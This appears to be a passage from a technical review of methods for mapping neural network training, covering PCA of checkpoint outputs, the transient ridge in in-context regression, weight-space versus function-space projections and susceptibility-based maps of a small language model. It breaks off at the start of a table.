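| Task diversity | Runs | Path on the map | End point | Lowest loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 3 | Direct | dMMSE | 0–40 |
| 6–8 | 2 | Nearly direct | dMMSE | 1,360–1,860 |
| 16–128 | 7 | Towards ridge, then away | dMMSE | 2,570–14,700 |
| 182–256 | 2 | Towards ridge, then partly away | Between the two | 24,900–29,700 |
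| 362 or more | 10 | Direct | Ridge | 28,300–150,000 |

Carroll and colleagues call the pattern in the middle rows "transient ridge". These models first learned a general method that worked on new tasks, then lost it as they specialised in the tasks on their list. Panwar and colleagues had already observed that the loss on new tasks falls and then rises in this setting. The map also shows that behaviour on a familiar task changes at the same time, and that the detour towards ridge grows as task diversity rises towards the threshold.

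### Whether the bends could be artefacts

PCA on a random walk also produces turning points, and Carroll and colleagues caution that the bends on their map need not have a meaningful cause. They trust the bends because, in each run with a transient ridge, the PC 2 score turns at about the step where the loss on new tasks is lowest. That loss is computed on different inputs and without PCA.

The turns also occur at different steps in different runs, as they should if they mark real events. The loss on new tasks is lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128, even though all the runs had the same length, checkpoints and learning rate schedule.

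Random walks produce a different pattern for many runs than for one, and the published map resembles neither of two simple cases. In the first, 24 networks start at the same point and move independently, in perpendicular steps of equal length, with evenly spaced checkpoints. The first 23 components would each explain about 3.5 per cent of the variance, so the first two would explain 7 per cent. On a plot of any two of these components, each run would follow a straight line away from the start. In the second case, all 24 networks follow the same random walk. The first two components would then explain 76 per cent, but the curves would lie on top of each other.

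The networks might instead all follow a similar curved path at different speeds, which is harder to rule out. Slower runs would then turn later, even if the turn had no particular meaning. Carroll and colleagues describe the shapes on their map as deformed Lissajous curves, so PCA probably does produce some of the curvature. But a difference in speed alone would not send 12 runs to dMMSE and 10 to ridge. Without the landmarks, one would see that the curves separated but not what distinguished their end points.

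### What two components leave out

The two-dimensional map leaves out the other 72.5 per cent of the variance. It preserves the same share of the average squared distance between checkpoints as of the variance, 27.5 per cent, so distances on the map are typically about half the true distances. Two checkpoints can coincide on the map and still give quite different predictions, and a run could pass directly over the ridge landmark without the network computing anything close to ridge regression.

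To address this, Carroll and colleagues also measured each model's distance from the two solutions using its full output vector. They used these distances to judge which models approximated dMMSE at the end of training and which approximated ridge when their loss on new tasks was lowest. The claim that a model approximated a particular solution should rest on these distances, which are better evidence than its position on the map.

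PC 3 and PC 4 show some of what is missing. PC 3 depends mostly on the first two predictions in each sequence, when the model has seen at most one example, and PC 4 mostly on the later predictions. In the plot of PC 2 against PC 4, the run with 128 tasks turns sharply away from ridge.

The explained variance is far below the 78 per cent that three components captured in each single run studied by Hoogland and colleagues. One likely reason is that dMMSE gives different predictions for each list of tasks. The 12 runs that ended near dMMSE were therefore approaching 12 different points, and two axes can't represent all the differences between them.

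The number of input sequences hardly affects the map, since 16 give curves similar to those from 512. The spacing of checkpoints matters more. The main analysis combines evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints. Using only the logarithmic ones gives similar curves, but using only the evenly spaced ones gives rather different curves. All the runs with up to 128 tasks reached their lowest loss on new tasks in the first 15,000 steps. This period supplies about 30 per cent of the rows in the combined set but only 10 per cent with even spacing, so the transient ridge has less influence on the axes when the spacing is even.

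The choice of runs has a similar effect. The researchers included about as many runs that ended near dMMSE as near ridge, so the contrast between these end points contributed a lot of variance. If nearly all the runs had used thousands of tasks, PC 2 might have measured something else. Three smaller transformers gave very similar PC curves, so the result does not depend on the exact architecture.

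### Loss against complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain the transient ridge with the same Bayesian trade-off between loss and complexity that Hoogland and colleagues use. The solution with the lowest free energy is favoured, and the LLC measures complexity. For an intermediate number of tasks, they expect ridge regression to have a higher loss than dMMSE but a lower LLC, because it doesn't require the network to store a list of tasks.

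Suppose ridge has an LLC 10 lower than dMMSE's and a loss 0.01 higher. The trade-off then favours ridge up to about 9,100 examples and dMMSE after that. If training on more tasks reduces the difference in loss to 0.001, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples. This matches the runs, where models trained on more tasks moved away from ridge later. With very few tasks, dMMSE should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge, so training should go straight to it.

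Carroll and colleagues tested the two parts of this explanation separately, and the results agreed with both. The difference in loss between the solutions shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The estimated LLC of the models that ended near dMMSE rises with the number of tasks, and it overtakes the LLC of the ridge models around the task diversity where the transient ridge begins.

However, the LLC stops rising above 32 tasks, even though memorising more tasks should make a model more complex. The researchers suggest that the networks may have learned dMMSE only incompletely. The plateau is consistent with the later turns, because a shrinking difference in loss would delay them even if the LLC stayed level. But there is no direct evidence that complexity rises between 32 and 128 tasks, where the detours towards ridge are largest.

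Another difficulty is that the estimates come from the end of training. The LLC for ridge comes from models with many tasks after 150,000 steps, but a model with 16 tasks comes closest to ridge around step 2,570, when its LLC may be very different. Carroll and colleagues therefore also tracked the LLC during training. In some runs with task counts at the lower end of the intermediate range, it rose sharply around the time the model turned away from ridge, as the explanation predicts. The rise was weaker or absent in runs with more tasks, where a general fall in the LLC across all the models at about the same time may have hidden it.

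The sampling is also least reliable for the final checkpoints of the runs with few tasks, where the chains had not fully settled. The comparison depends on these runs because they provide the low end of the rising LLC curve.

### Runs that never leave ridge

According to the Bayesian account, every model with a finite list of tasks should eventually switch to dMMSE, because the solution with lower loss always becomes more probable once there are enough examples. But the models with 362 or more tasks were still near ridge at the end of training.

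Carroll and colleagues consider several possible reasons. The networks may be too small to store so many tasks, or they may need more training. They may also lose the ability to change when many of their weights shrink to zero, as happened in the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues. Or training may not follow the Bayesian rule. The smaller architectures had a slightly lower threshold, which gives some support to the explanation based on network size, but Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion.

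With 362, 512 and 724 tasks, the reported loss on new tasks was lowest between steps 28,300 and 39,900, and training continued for at least 110,000 steps after that. These models could have been drifting away from ridge very gradually, but a nearly flat loss curve with a little noise could also have its lowest point there.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did find a slow drift. They trained transformers on three problems: regression, classification, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. For each problem they worked out a general solution G and a memorising solution M, and gave every checkpoint a single coordinate,

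½ + (distance from G − distance from M) / (2 × distance between G and M).

This is 0 at the general solution and 1 at the memorising one. On the urn problem it kept rising slowly towards 1 even with many tasks.

Because this coordinate doesn't use PCA, it can't contain PCA's artefacts. But computing it requires knowing both solutions beforehand, whereas Carroll and colleagues found the contrast between ridge and dMMSE without specifying either. A model equally far from both solutions gets a coordinate of 0.5, whether it lies halfway between them or behaves like neither, so Wurgaft and colleagues also reported the absolute distances.

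Wurgaft and colleagues also explain the switch by a trade-off between loss and complexity, but they measure a solution's complexity by compressing the code and data needed to write it down and taking the size of the smallest result. Unlike the LLC, this measure doesn't require finding a trained network that implements the solution. After they fitted three parameters for each problem, their formula's predictions correlated with the measured coordinate at 0.98 or higher on all three problems. The formula also implies that the time before the switch grows faster than the number of tasks and could become practically infinite once the two solutions make nearly the same predictions.

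*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) proposes a true threshold instead. It studies sequences generated by Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends on the current one. The delay between learning the general solution and starting to memorise appears to grow without limit as the number of chains approaches a critical value, above which the model would never memorise. In a run of fixed length, a model that would never memorise is very hard to distinguish from one that would start very late.

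### Ridge as an unfinished dMMSE

A newer account doesn't rely on competition between two solutions. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and can't learn new ones. As the amount of data grows, it goes through the same sequence as the transformers. It first predicts using the average training task, then approximates ridge regression, and finally memorises the tasks.

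They explain this by writing dMMSE as a sum of polynomial terms of increasing degree. The terms up to degree three together approximate ridge regression. Kernel methods learn low-degree terms first, so a model training towards dMMSE passes close to ridge. On this account, ridge, the general solution, is an underfitted version of dMMSE, the memorising one.

Turnbull and Simon then tested the idea on 12-layer transformers. They gave each model 256 tasks and mainly varied the kurtosis of the task distribution, which reflects how heavy its tails are, while keeping the mean and covariance fixed. With ordinary random tasks, the transformer approached ridge and then began to memorise. It began to memorise later when they reduced the kurtosis to 30 per cent, and it stayed with the general solution throughout training when they removed the kurtosis.

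All three transformers had the same number of tasks to store, so that number can't explain why they behaved differently. According to Turnbull and Simon, small differences in the loss of the memorising solution don't explain it either. This seriously challenges the simplest version of the trade-off between loss and complexity. The challenge isn't decisive, because Turnbull and Simon didn't measure the LLC of these models, and some sets of tasks may be harder to memorise than others of the same size.

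The joint map is good evidence for the route the models took, but it can't show why they took it, because both accounts predict that a run will bend towards ridge and then away.

### Shared maps of other models

*The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) applies a related method to image classifiers. It maps the predictions of networks with different architectures and training methods together. The map also has two fixed reference points, as described in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025). One is complete ignorance, where every class has the same probability, and the other is the correct answer for every image. Nearly all the networks start close to the first and move towards the second along similar paths.

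This map uses InPCA, a version of PCA for probability distributions. Two dimensions preserve 71 per cent of the structure in the distances between models. That figure isn't comparable with the 27.5 per cent for the transformers, because InPCA measures distance differently. Some InPCA coordinates reduce the distance between points instead of adding to it, so two models can appear far apart on the map even when the distance between them is zero.

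Mao and colleagues found that simple linear classifiers move through a similar region to deep networks, and that axes computed from the linear models alone represent the deep networks fairly well. They attribute the small number of dimensions to the structure of the data and the task. Networks that follow similar paths on a shared map may therefore have different internal mechanisms.

The 2023 study also accounts for runs that learn at different speeds by comparing two trajectories at points of equal progress instead of equal training time. Applying this method to the regression transformers could distinguish runs that took different routes from runs that followed the same route more slowly.

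*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) represents each of 1,018 language models by the log-probabilities it gives to a fixed set of texts. Its map uses t-SNE, which keeps similar models close together but doesn't reliably preserve long distances, so the shape of a training path on such a map would mean little. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) compute the same kind of vector for training checkpoints, including those of the Pythia models. This puts models of different sizes and random seeds in one space, where a joint PCA would be straightforward.

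Ordinary text has no known optimal solution to use as a landmark, as ridge regression is used, but simple predictors could still be useful. For example, a table of bigram frequencies gives a probability for every next token, so one could project its log-probabilities onto the same axes as a language model's. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, this landmark would show whether the path bends near step 900, the bigram boundary that their search for forms missed.

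## Projecting weights or projecting outputs

The shared maps all record network outputs. The rows of the trajectory matrix could instead hold each checkpoint's weights, and researchers were making such plots long before anyone applied essential dynamics to transformers. Hoogland and colleagues' definition of the method includes these plots, since it allows any quantity that depends on the weights. But the two kinds of plot can bend at different times, because the outputs may change greatly after a small change in the weights, or not at all after a large one.

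### Different weights, same function

Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

f(x) = v₁ × ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ × ReLU(w₂x).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Network A has the weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = −2, v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 1. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order. Network C has A's incoming weights (the w's) multiplied by ten and A's outgoing weights (the v's) divided by ten. Network D is A with v₁ lowered from 3 to 2.

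| Network | w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂ | Outputs for x = 1 and x = −1 | Distance from A in weight space | Distance from A in function space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −2, 3, 1 | 3, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2, 1, 1, 3 | 3, 2 | 5.1 | 0 |
| C | 10, −20, 0.3, 0.1 | 3, 2 | 20.3 | 0 |
| D | 1, −2, 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |

A, B and C give the same output for every input. But the network nearest to A in weight space is D, the only one that gives different outputs.

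Both symmetries apply to large networks. Reordering the eight attention heads in each layer of the small language model gives about 1.6 billion weight settings with identical outputs. The rescaling in network C works for any pair of neighbouring ReLU layers, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity to a standard range, so the unit's incoming weights can be scaled up together without changing the output or any other weights.

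Interpolating between the weights of two equivalent networks usually gives a network that is not equivalent to them. For example, the average of A and B has the weights −0.5, −0.5, 2 and 2, so it outputs 0 for x = 1, while A and B both output 3.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) shows that averaging the weights of real networks can be just as destructive. It used 50 small transformers with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. The models sorted elliptic curves, a kind of equation studied in number theory, into two classes. On average, two models gave the same answer for 99.2 per cent of test curves. They would have agreed on about 98 per cent if their mistakes had been independent, so they shared many of their errors. Konda then mixed the weights of each of the 1,225 pairs in varying proportions and recorded each pair's lowest accuracy. These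 lowest accuracies averaged 44 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Konda did not reorder the units to match before mixing, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from ordering alone. Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained small classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, with ten random seeds for each period. Guan did reorder the hidden units to match across the ten networks within each period, and then applied PCA to all the weights. Matching makes those ten networks easier to compare, but it also brings their weights closer together by itself, so some of any clustering on a plot could come from the matching instead of the data.

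### Symmetries within a single run

Reordering units is mainly a problem for comparisons between runs. Within a run, training is unlikely to swap two units, because a network that moved gradually from one ordering to the other would have to pass through much worse functions on the way.

Rescaling can happen within a run, because a smooth path leads from A to C along which the function never changes. The loss is constant along that path, so the gradient can't push the weights along it, but weight decay, large steps and AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately, can. Li and colleagues tracked the overall size of the weights in a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalisation. Without weight decay, it grew steadily throughout training, and with weight decay, it fell quickly at first. A projection of the weights would show this growth or shrinkage as movement, although much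 of it doesn't affect the outputs.

Scale also determines which weights dominate the PCA. Suppose w₁ and v₁ vary by equal amounts during a run of network A. If we multiply every checkpoint's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the outputs are the same at every step. But w₁ now has 10,000 times the variance of v₁, so the first component may be completely different. A turning point in the weights can therefore depend on the choice of scale, which is arbitrary because it doesn't affect the network's behaviour.

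### What outputs leave out

In function space, A, B and C are a single point, so neither symmetry matters. However, the record depends on the choice of inputs. If a researcher recorded the output only for x = 1, raising v₂ from 1 to 5 would change the output for x = −1 from 2 to 10 without moving the recorded point.

For language models, the choice of text has the same effect. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the probabilities that models give to fixed responses after fixed prompts, whereas earlier maps used the probabilities of free-standing texts. A change in how a model answers questions could be large on a prompt-response map but small on the earlier kind.

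Outputs also don't show internal changes that have no effect yet. If v₂ were 0, the second unit would be disconnected, and w₂ could double without changing the output for any input. The difference would appear only once v₂ began to grow. The language model's induction circuit may have developed a little like this, since its heads began to read from and write to the same directions thousands of steps before the circuit was complete.

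Projecting the weights might not reveal such preparation, because most of that model's weights only convert tokens to vectors and back, and a change in a few heads could easily be too small to notice among them. Measuring the heads directly, as the newer susceptibility maps do, is a better way to look for it.

### When the loss is a distance

For a network trained on squared error, position in function space also determines the loss. Let f be the list of n recorded outputs and y the list of correct ones. The average squared error satisfies

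n × loss = (f₁ − y₁)² + … + (fₙ − yₙ)² = ‖f − y‖²,

so the loss is the squared distance to the target, divided by n. If the correct outputs are (2, 2), network A is 1 unit away at (3, 2) and its loss is 0.5. Every other network with that loss is on the circle of radius 1 around (2, 2). Weight space has nothing so simple, since A, B and C have equal losses at widely separated points.

Hoogland and colleagues use this identity to connect the shape of the trajectory with the loss. The first three derivatives of the loss over time are zero at some step if and only if the trajectory has fourth-order contact there with a sphere centred on the target. Their forms use the same condition with a different centre.

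A PC plot shows only part of this distance, so a checkpoint could lie exactly on the projected target and still have a high loss.

The identity also requires the recorded outputs to be the ones used to compute the loss. It holds for the predictions that Carroll and colleagues recorded, but not for the regression outputs of Hoogland and colleagues, because most of those are not used in the loss.

### Why language models are different

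Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct next token, rather than on a squared distance. Suppose the vocabulary has two words and the right word's logit is higher than the other's by z. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is 0.69 at z = 0, 0.0067 at z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10, so almost all of the reduction happens in the first five units. The loss keeps falling as z grows, so no finite value of z minimizes it.

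If either word could come next, the best z is finite. But adding the same number to both logits doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so the best values of z form a line. Near that line the loss is roughly quadratic, and changing a likely word's logit affects it more than changing an unlikely word's. Ordinary distance in logit space weights all logits equally.

The loss can't be calculated from only a sample of the logits. With logits of 3 for "mat", 2 for "floor" and 0 for "moon", the loss on "mat" is 0.35. If the logit for "floor" rises to 5, the loss becomes 2.13, but a record that contains only the logit for "mat" stays the same. We therefore can't work out the language model's loss from its essential dynamics curve, and a bend in the curve need not correspond to any change in the loss.

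### Log-likelihood vectors

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* gives each language model an output vector with a simple relation to the loss. The vector has one coordinate per text, the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. The model's total loss on a text is minus this coordinate, so its average loss per text is minus the average coordinate. Points of equal average loss therefore form flat, parallel sheets instead of spheres, and lowering the loss means moving in one fixed direction.

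The paper separates movement in that direction from the rest. Suppose a model's log-likelihoods on two texts change from (−10, −20) to (−7, −19). The changes are 3 and 1, so the squared distance is 10. The average rises by 2, which accounts for 2 × 2² = 8 of the 10. The other 2 comes from the first text gaining more than the average and the second gaining less.

This second part is related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are by averaging the log of the ratio between the probabilities they give. If both models are close to the true distribution of the texts, the variance across texts of the difference between the models' log-likelihoods is approximately twice the KL divergence. In the example the variance is 1, so the divergence is about 0.5 nats.

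For 1,018 finished models and 10,000 texts, 42 dimensions were enough to capture 90 per cent of the variation left after removing each model's average. That is a small fraction of 10,000, but far more than the two or three components in a typical plot.

Removing the average could help essential dynamics, because the overall fall in loss would no longer dominate the first component. But it is risky early in training, when models are far from the true distribution. A checkpoint that improved by the same amount on every text would not move on such a map.

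### Early maps of both kinds

Researchers were already comparing networks by their functions, because weights are not comparable, before the work on transformers. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) investigated whether networks whose layers had first trained on unlabelled images ended up somewhere different from networks that started from random weights. The reordering problem ruled out comparing the weights directly, so they joined each checkpoint's outputs on all the test images of handwritten digits into one long vector. They mapped 50 networks of each kind together, using both t-SNE and Isomap, which better preserves the overall layout.

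The two groups started in different regions of function space and stayed there. Within each group, the paths initially moved together, then separated after about seven passes through the training data and never came close again. Erhan and colleagues took this as a sign that each network was settling into a different local minimum.

The separation between the groups appears with both methods, which makes it fairly convincing. The shapes of individual paths are less reliable, because t-SNE can create them. Kishino and colleagues saw a spiral late in training in a three-dimensional t-SNE map of a Pythia model. The spiral's period depended on how many neighbours t-SNE considered, and they concluded that it was mainly an artefact.

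Li and colleagues projected weights instead. They first showed that two random directions capture almost none of a training path, because random directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to it. They then applied PCA to the weights of their nine-layer classifier, saved after each pass through the data. Two components captured between 40 and 90 per cent of the variation, depending on the batch size and other settings. They took this as evidence that training follows a very low-dimensional path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein cast doubt on this a few months later, because a random walk also puts 76 per cent of its variance into two components.

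Some of the paths had a kink where the learning rate dropped. The drop caused the kink, so it was not an artefact of PCA. But a researcher who didn't know the training schedule might have taken the kink for a new stage of learning.

Weight plots have one advantage over function-space maps. Every point on the plane is a setting of the weights, so one can run that network and colour the plane by its loss, whereas a point in function space may be a list of outputs that no network of that size can produce. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) still uses weight plots, for networks that solve physical equations, and finds that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the plane of the first two components. However, Li and colleagues had warned that a surface can look convex in a two-dimensional plot without being convex in the full space.

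*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) applies PCA to attention weights in networks that first memorise and later generalise, and it does test its result against random walks. The first component held 68 to 83 per cent of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline. This is good evidence against a walk without drift, in which the first component holds 61 per cent if the steps are equal. It is weaker evidence of anything special about grokking, because a steady drift also raises the first component's share. These runs used strong weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero and could cause such a drift.

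Hoogland and colleagues made one direct comparison of the two spaces for transformers in 2024. Their plot of PC scores beside those of a random walk also includes the regression model's weights. Many of the weights' scores, like those of the outputs, looked like cosines only during certain stages. The comparison was made by eye to check for cosines, so it doesn't establish whether the weights and outputs turned at the same steps for the same reasons.

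### Weights that drift while behaviour settles

Kishino and colleagues measured the difference between the two spaces on a much larger scale. They used Pythia checkpoints from models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and represented each one by its log-likelihoods on 10,000 texts. From a starting checkpoint, they measured how the squared distance grew with the number of further training steps, once for the weights and once for the log-likelihoods. They then fitted a power law,

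squared distance ∝ (number of steps)^c.

Steady movement in a straight line gives c = 2, a random walk gives c = 1, and jitter around a fixed point gives c = 0. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponents were:

| Parameters | c for weights | c for log-likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.1 | 0.15 |
| 1 billion | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.90 | 0.26 |
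| 6.9 billion | 0.92 | 0.33 |

Between step 1,000 and step 10,000, the squared distance grows by a factor of 10 with an exponent of 1, but by a factor of only 1.6 with an exponent of 0.2. The weights were therefore still moving much like a random walk while the models' behaviour was changing very little. The exponents were closer early in training, at about 1.2 for the weights and 0.8 for the outputs.

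For essential dynamics, this is a strong reason to distrust late turning points in the weights, because PCA produces turning points even from a random walk. PCA on the outputs can also produce artefacts, but late in training the outputs don't behave like a simple random walk.

Kishino and colleagues explain the gap mainly by symmetry, since many settings of the weights give the same function. Reordering can't be the whole reason, because networks like A and B are far apart and a slowly drifting training run doesn't jump between them. Continuous directions that leave the outputs unchanged are a more plausible explanation, and the paper also connects the symmetries to such flat directions.

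Jitter could also produce a low exponent. Suppose each checkpoint's log-likelihoods vary randomly around a slowly drifting average, and 1,000 steps of drift add 7 per cent as much squared distance as the jitter. The squared distance would then also grow by a factor of 1.6 between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Kishino and colleagues call their own account of the causes preliminary.

Their log-likelihood maps also put all the models on shared axes, which is impossible with weights when the models have different numbers of them. They had to map each model's weights separately and rotate one of the curves by hand to roughly match the direction of the others. In a joint PCA of the log-likelihoods, the leading scores of all five model sizes nearly coincided during training. This fits Mao and colleagues' earlier finding that very different image classifiers pass through the same low-dimensional region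 of predictions. The five sizes differed mainly in the lower components, so a two-dimensional map would have hidden most of what distinguishes a small model from a large one.

The choice of texts seems to matter little as long as they come from the same source. With a second random sample of 10,000 texts, the divergences between checkpoints of the 410-million-parameter model correlated at 0.99 with those from the first sample. Kishino and colleagues did not test texts from other domains.

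They also discarded the 300 texts whose log-likelihood jumped most between neighbouring checkpoints, which stabilised the measurements. The most extreme was a meaningless repetitive string of symbols. This step could be a mistake in a study of developmental stages, because log-likelihood on repetitive text would also be expected to jump suddenly when a model learns to copy.

### Choosing between them

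Projecting outputs is better for finding out when a model's behaviour changed or whether two runs learned the same thing. Projecting weights is better for questions about the optimiser, such as what a drop in the learning rate did or whether the parameters have stopped moving. Weights can also reveal faulty checkpoints. Kishino and colleagues excluded one checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model because its weights were abnormally far from those of neighbouring checkpoints, and they suspect it was saved incorrectly.

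If the weights turn and the outputs don't, the likely explanations are a change in the training schedule, movement along a symmetry, or an internal change that doesn't affect the outputs on the recorded inputs. Running the same checkpoints on different inputs can test part of the last explanation with little extra work. If the outputs still don't turn, one would have to examine the components themselves.

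Conversely, the outputs can bend when the weights do not, because outputs are not a linear function of the weights. In the two-unit network, suppose v₁ stays at 3 while w₁ rises steadily from −1 to 1. The output for x = 1 stays at 0 until w₁ passes zero, then climbs to 3. The path in function space changes abruptly at that point, although the path in weight space is straight. The lack of a matching bend in the weights is therefore no reason to doubt a bend in the outputs.

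Agreement between the weight and output projections is weaker evidence than it seems. Both use the same checkpoints, so if the weights and outputs each followed a random walk with equal steps, their PC 2 scores would both turn halfway through the recording. To be convincing, a shared turning point needs to stay at the same point in training in both projections when the researcher changes where the recording starts and ends.

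## Maps of development built from susceptibilities

On an essential dynamics plot, each point is a whole checkpoint and a training run is a curve. A newer kind of map shows the inside of one checkpoint at a time. Each point is a token in its context, such as "Dursley" after "Mrs", and two tokens lie close together if the parts of the network respond to them in similar ways. Researchers redraw the map at each checkpoint and look for changes in how the tokens are arranged. A new stage of development would appear as a group of tokens separating from the rest, rather than as a turning point or cusp, because the map has no path through time.

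### Measuring a susceptibility

In physics, magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a small external field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *Structural Inference*. The network replaces the material, and a small change in the data replaces the field.

The calculation starts with a checkpoint w* and one component of the network, C, usually an attention head. Let L(w) be the average loss with weights w, and define

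φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*),

where only the weights in C may differ from their trained values. This is the rise in the loss when only that head changes. A sampler of the kind used to estimate the LLC then visits many settings of the weights near the checkpoint. The average of φ over these settings is, apart from a constant factor, an LLC estimate for the head alone.

Now suppose we replace a small share h of the data with copies of one example, in which the token y follows the context x. The sampler would favour slightly different weights, and the average ⟨φ⟩ would change. The susceptibility is the rate of that change,

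χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0,

where nβ sets how strongly the loss restrains the sampler.

Nobody has to run the sampler again on the altered data. Let ℓ be the loss on the chosen token. The change in the data multiplies the probability of each sampled setting by roughly e^(−nβh(ℓ − L)), so settings that predict this token badly become less likely. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) illustrate in *Patterning in Practice*, this moves the average of φ only if φ and ℓ − L vary together. The susceptibility is therefore a covariance:

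χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L].

For example, suppose the sampler visits three settings of a head's weights equally often. These settings raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the token's loss exceeds the average loss by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The covariance is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013. With nβ = 30, the value used in the experiments, giving this token 1 per cent of the data would lower the average of φ from 0.2 to 0.196.

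By convention, a negative susceptibility means the head "expresses" the token, or helps predict it, because changes that damage the head's contribution also make the token less likely. A positive susceptibility means the head "suppresses" the token. Repeating the measurement for each of the H heads gives the token's vector, (χ₁, χ₂, …, χ_H).

### A complication with the sign

The published estimator makes the sign harder to interpret. Because φ holds the rest of the network fixed, every average that involves φ comes from a sampler that moves only the head's weights. But the average of ℓ − L on its own comes from a sampler that moves the whole network. If g stands for ℓ − L, the estimate works out as

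−Cov_head[φ, g] + ⟨φ⟩_head × (⟨g⟩_all − ⟨g⟩_head),

where the subscripts show which weights the sampler moves. In the example, ⟨g⟩_head is 1.2. If g averages 1.5 when all the weights move, the second term adds 0.06 and the susceptibility becomes +0.047. The sign now indicates suppression, although the head helps to predict the token exactly as before.

The second term is large for tokens whose predictions get worse than average when the whole network is disturbed, and it shifts the values for all heads in the same direction. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) mentions that the raw susceptibilities to induction patterns, where the text repeats an earlier pair of tokens, are positive even for the induction heads, which predict such repetitions. The second term may explain this oddity. Comparing heads or tokens with each other is therefore safer than interpreting the sign of a single value.

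### The serpent and its fin

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used these vectors to map a model's development. They studied the small two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues, which has 16 attention heads, so each token has 16 coordinates. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of 13 collections of text, including code, legal opinions and emails, for a total of 260,000 points. They coloured the points by eight patterns, such as word starts, word ends, numbers, spacing and induction patterns, but did not use the colours to place the points.

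The researchers used UMAP to plot the 16-dimensional points in three dimensions. Biologists often use this method to compare cells by the activity of their genes. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, 45 in this case, and then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close together.

The maps show the model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, near the ends of four of the five stages found with the LLC. Because the checkpoints were chosen using those stages, the maps aren't independent evidence of where the boundaries are. A separate record tracks the average susceptibility for each pattern at more closely spaced points in training.

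The final map is a long, thin body with bands of colour, which the researchers call the "rainbow serpent". A token's position along the body depends mainly on its average susceptibility across all the attention heads. The paper is inconsistent about where word starts lie, putting them near the serpent's head in one passage and saying they moved towards the tail in another. The PCA by Baker and colleagues supports placing them near the tail.

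At step 900 the colours are mixed, and at step 9,000 most of the body still looks scrambled. By step 17,500 the body is thicker, with induction patterns along the belly and word ends along the back. The induction heads develop in the same period. The average susceptibility to induction patterns begins to rise slowly around step 2,000 and starts rising quickly sometime before step 10,000. This fits earlier evidence that the heads in the circuit began to connect long before the circuit was complete.

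The maps also have a feature that nobody had been looking for, which the researchers call the spacing fin. By step 9,000, a group of spacing tokens (spaces, tabs and line breaks) has separated from the body. The group rejoins the body at the tail end by step 17,500 and at the other end by the end of training. The fin's tokens follow runs of other spacing tokens, and these runs generally get longer towards its outer edge, where some contain hundreds of tokens.

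Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they don't explain how. The map shows that the heads respond differently to long and short runs of spaces, which they could do without counting. For example, a head that averages information over recent tokens would also respond differently as spaces filled more of its context.

Maps from three more training runs, with different initial weights and data order, have a similar layout, including the bands and the fin. Different heads form the induction circuit in each run, so the layout doesn't depend on which head does which job. The fin's tokens separate from the body in only one of these three runs, so separation and reattachment don't seem to be necessary steps in its development. All four runs use the same tokeniser, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens. The fin might be much less prominent with another tokeniser.

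### Which features depend on UMAP

UMAP is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, and distances between separate groups are much less reliable. Suppose one pair of groups is 10 units apart and another pair is 1,000 units apart. If no point in either pair has a neighbour in the opposite group, the neighbourhoods give little information about which gap is larger, and UMAP may draw both gaps the same size. UMAP also tends to spread points evenly, so a crowded region can look as sparse as an empty one. The width of the serpent and the length of its fin therefore don't measure distances in the original data.

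The settings also matter, because UMAP can break a continuous cloud into false clusters when it uses too few neighbours. Wang and colleagues tried values from 15 up to the equivalent of about 8,000 and discarded any feature that did not appear throughout. They also varied how tightly UMAP may pack neighbouring points, which made little difference. This is good evidence that the main features don't come from one choice of settings, although it doesn't rule out a distortion common to all UMAP plots.

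Linear PCA is a stronger check because its distances have a fixed meaning. The researchers applied it to the same table of susceptibilities, with these results:

| Feature of the UMAP map | Evidence without UMAP |
|---|---|
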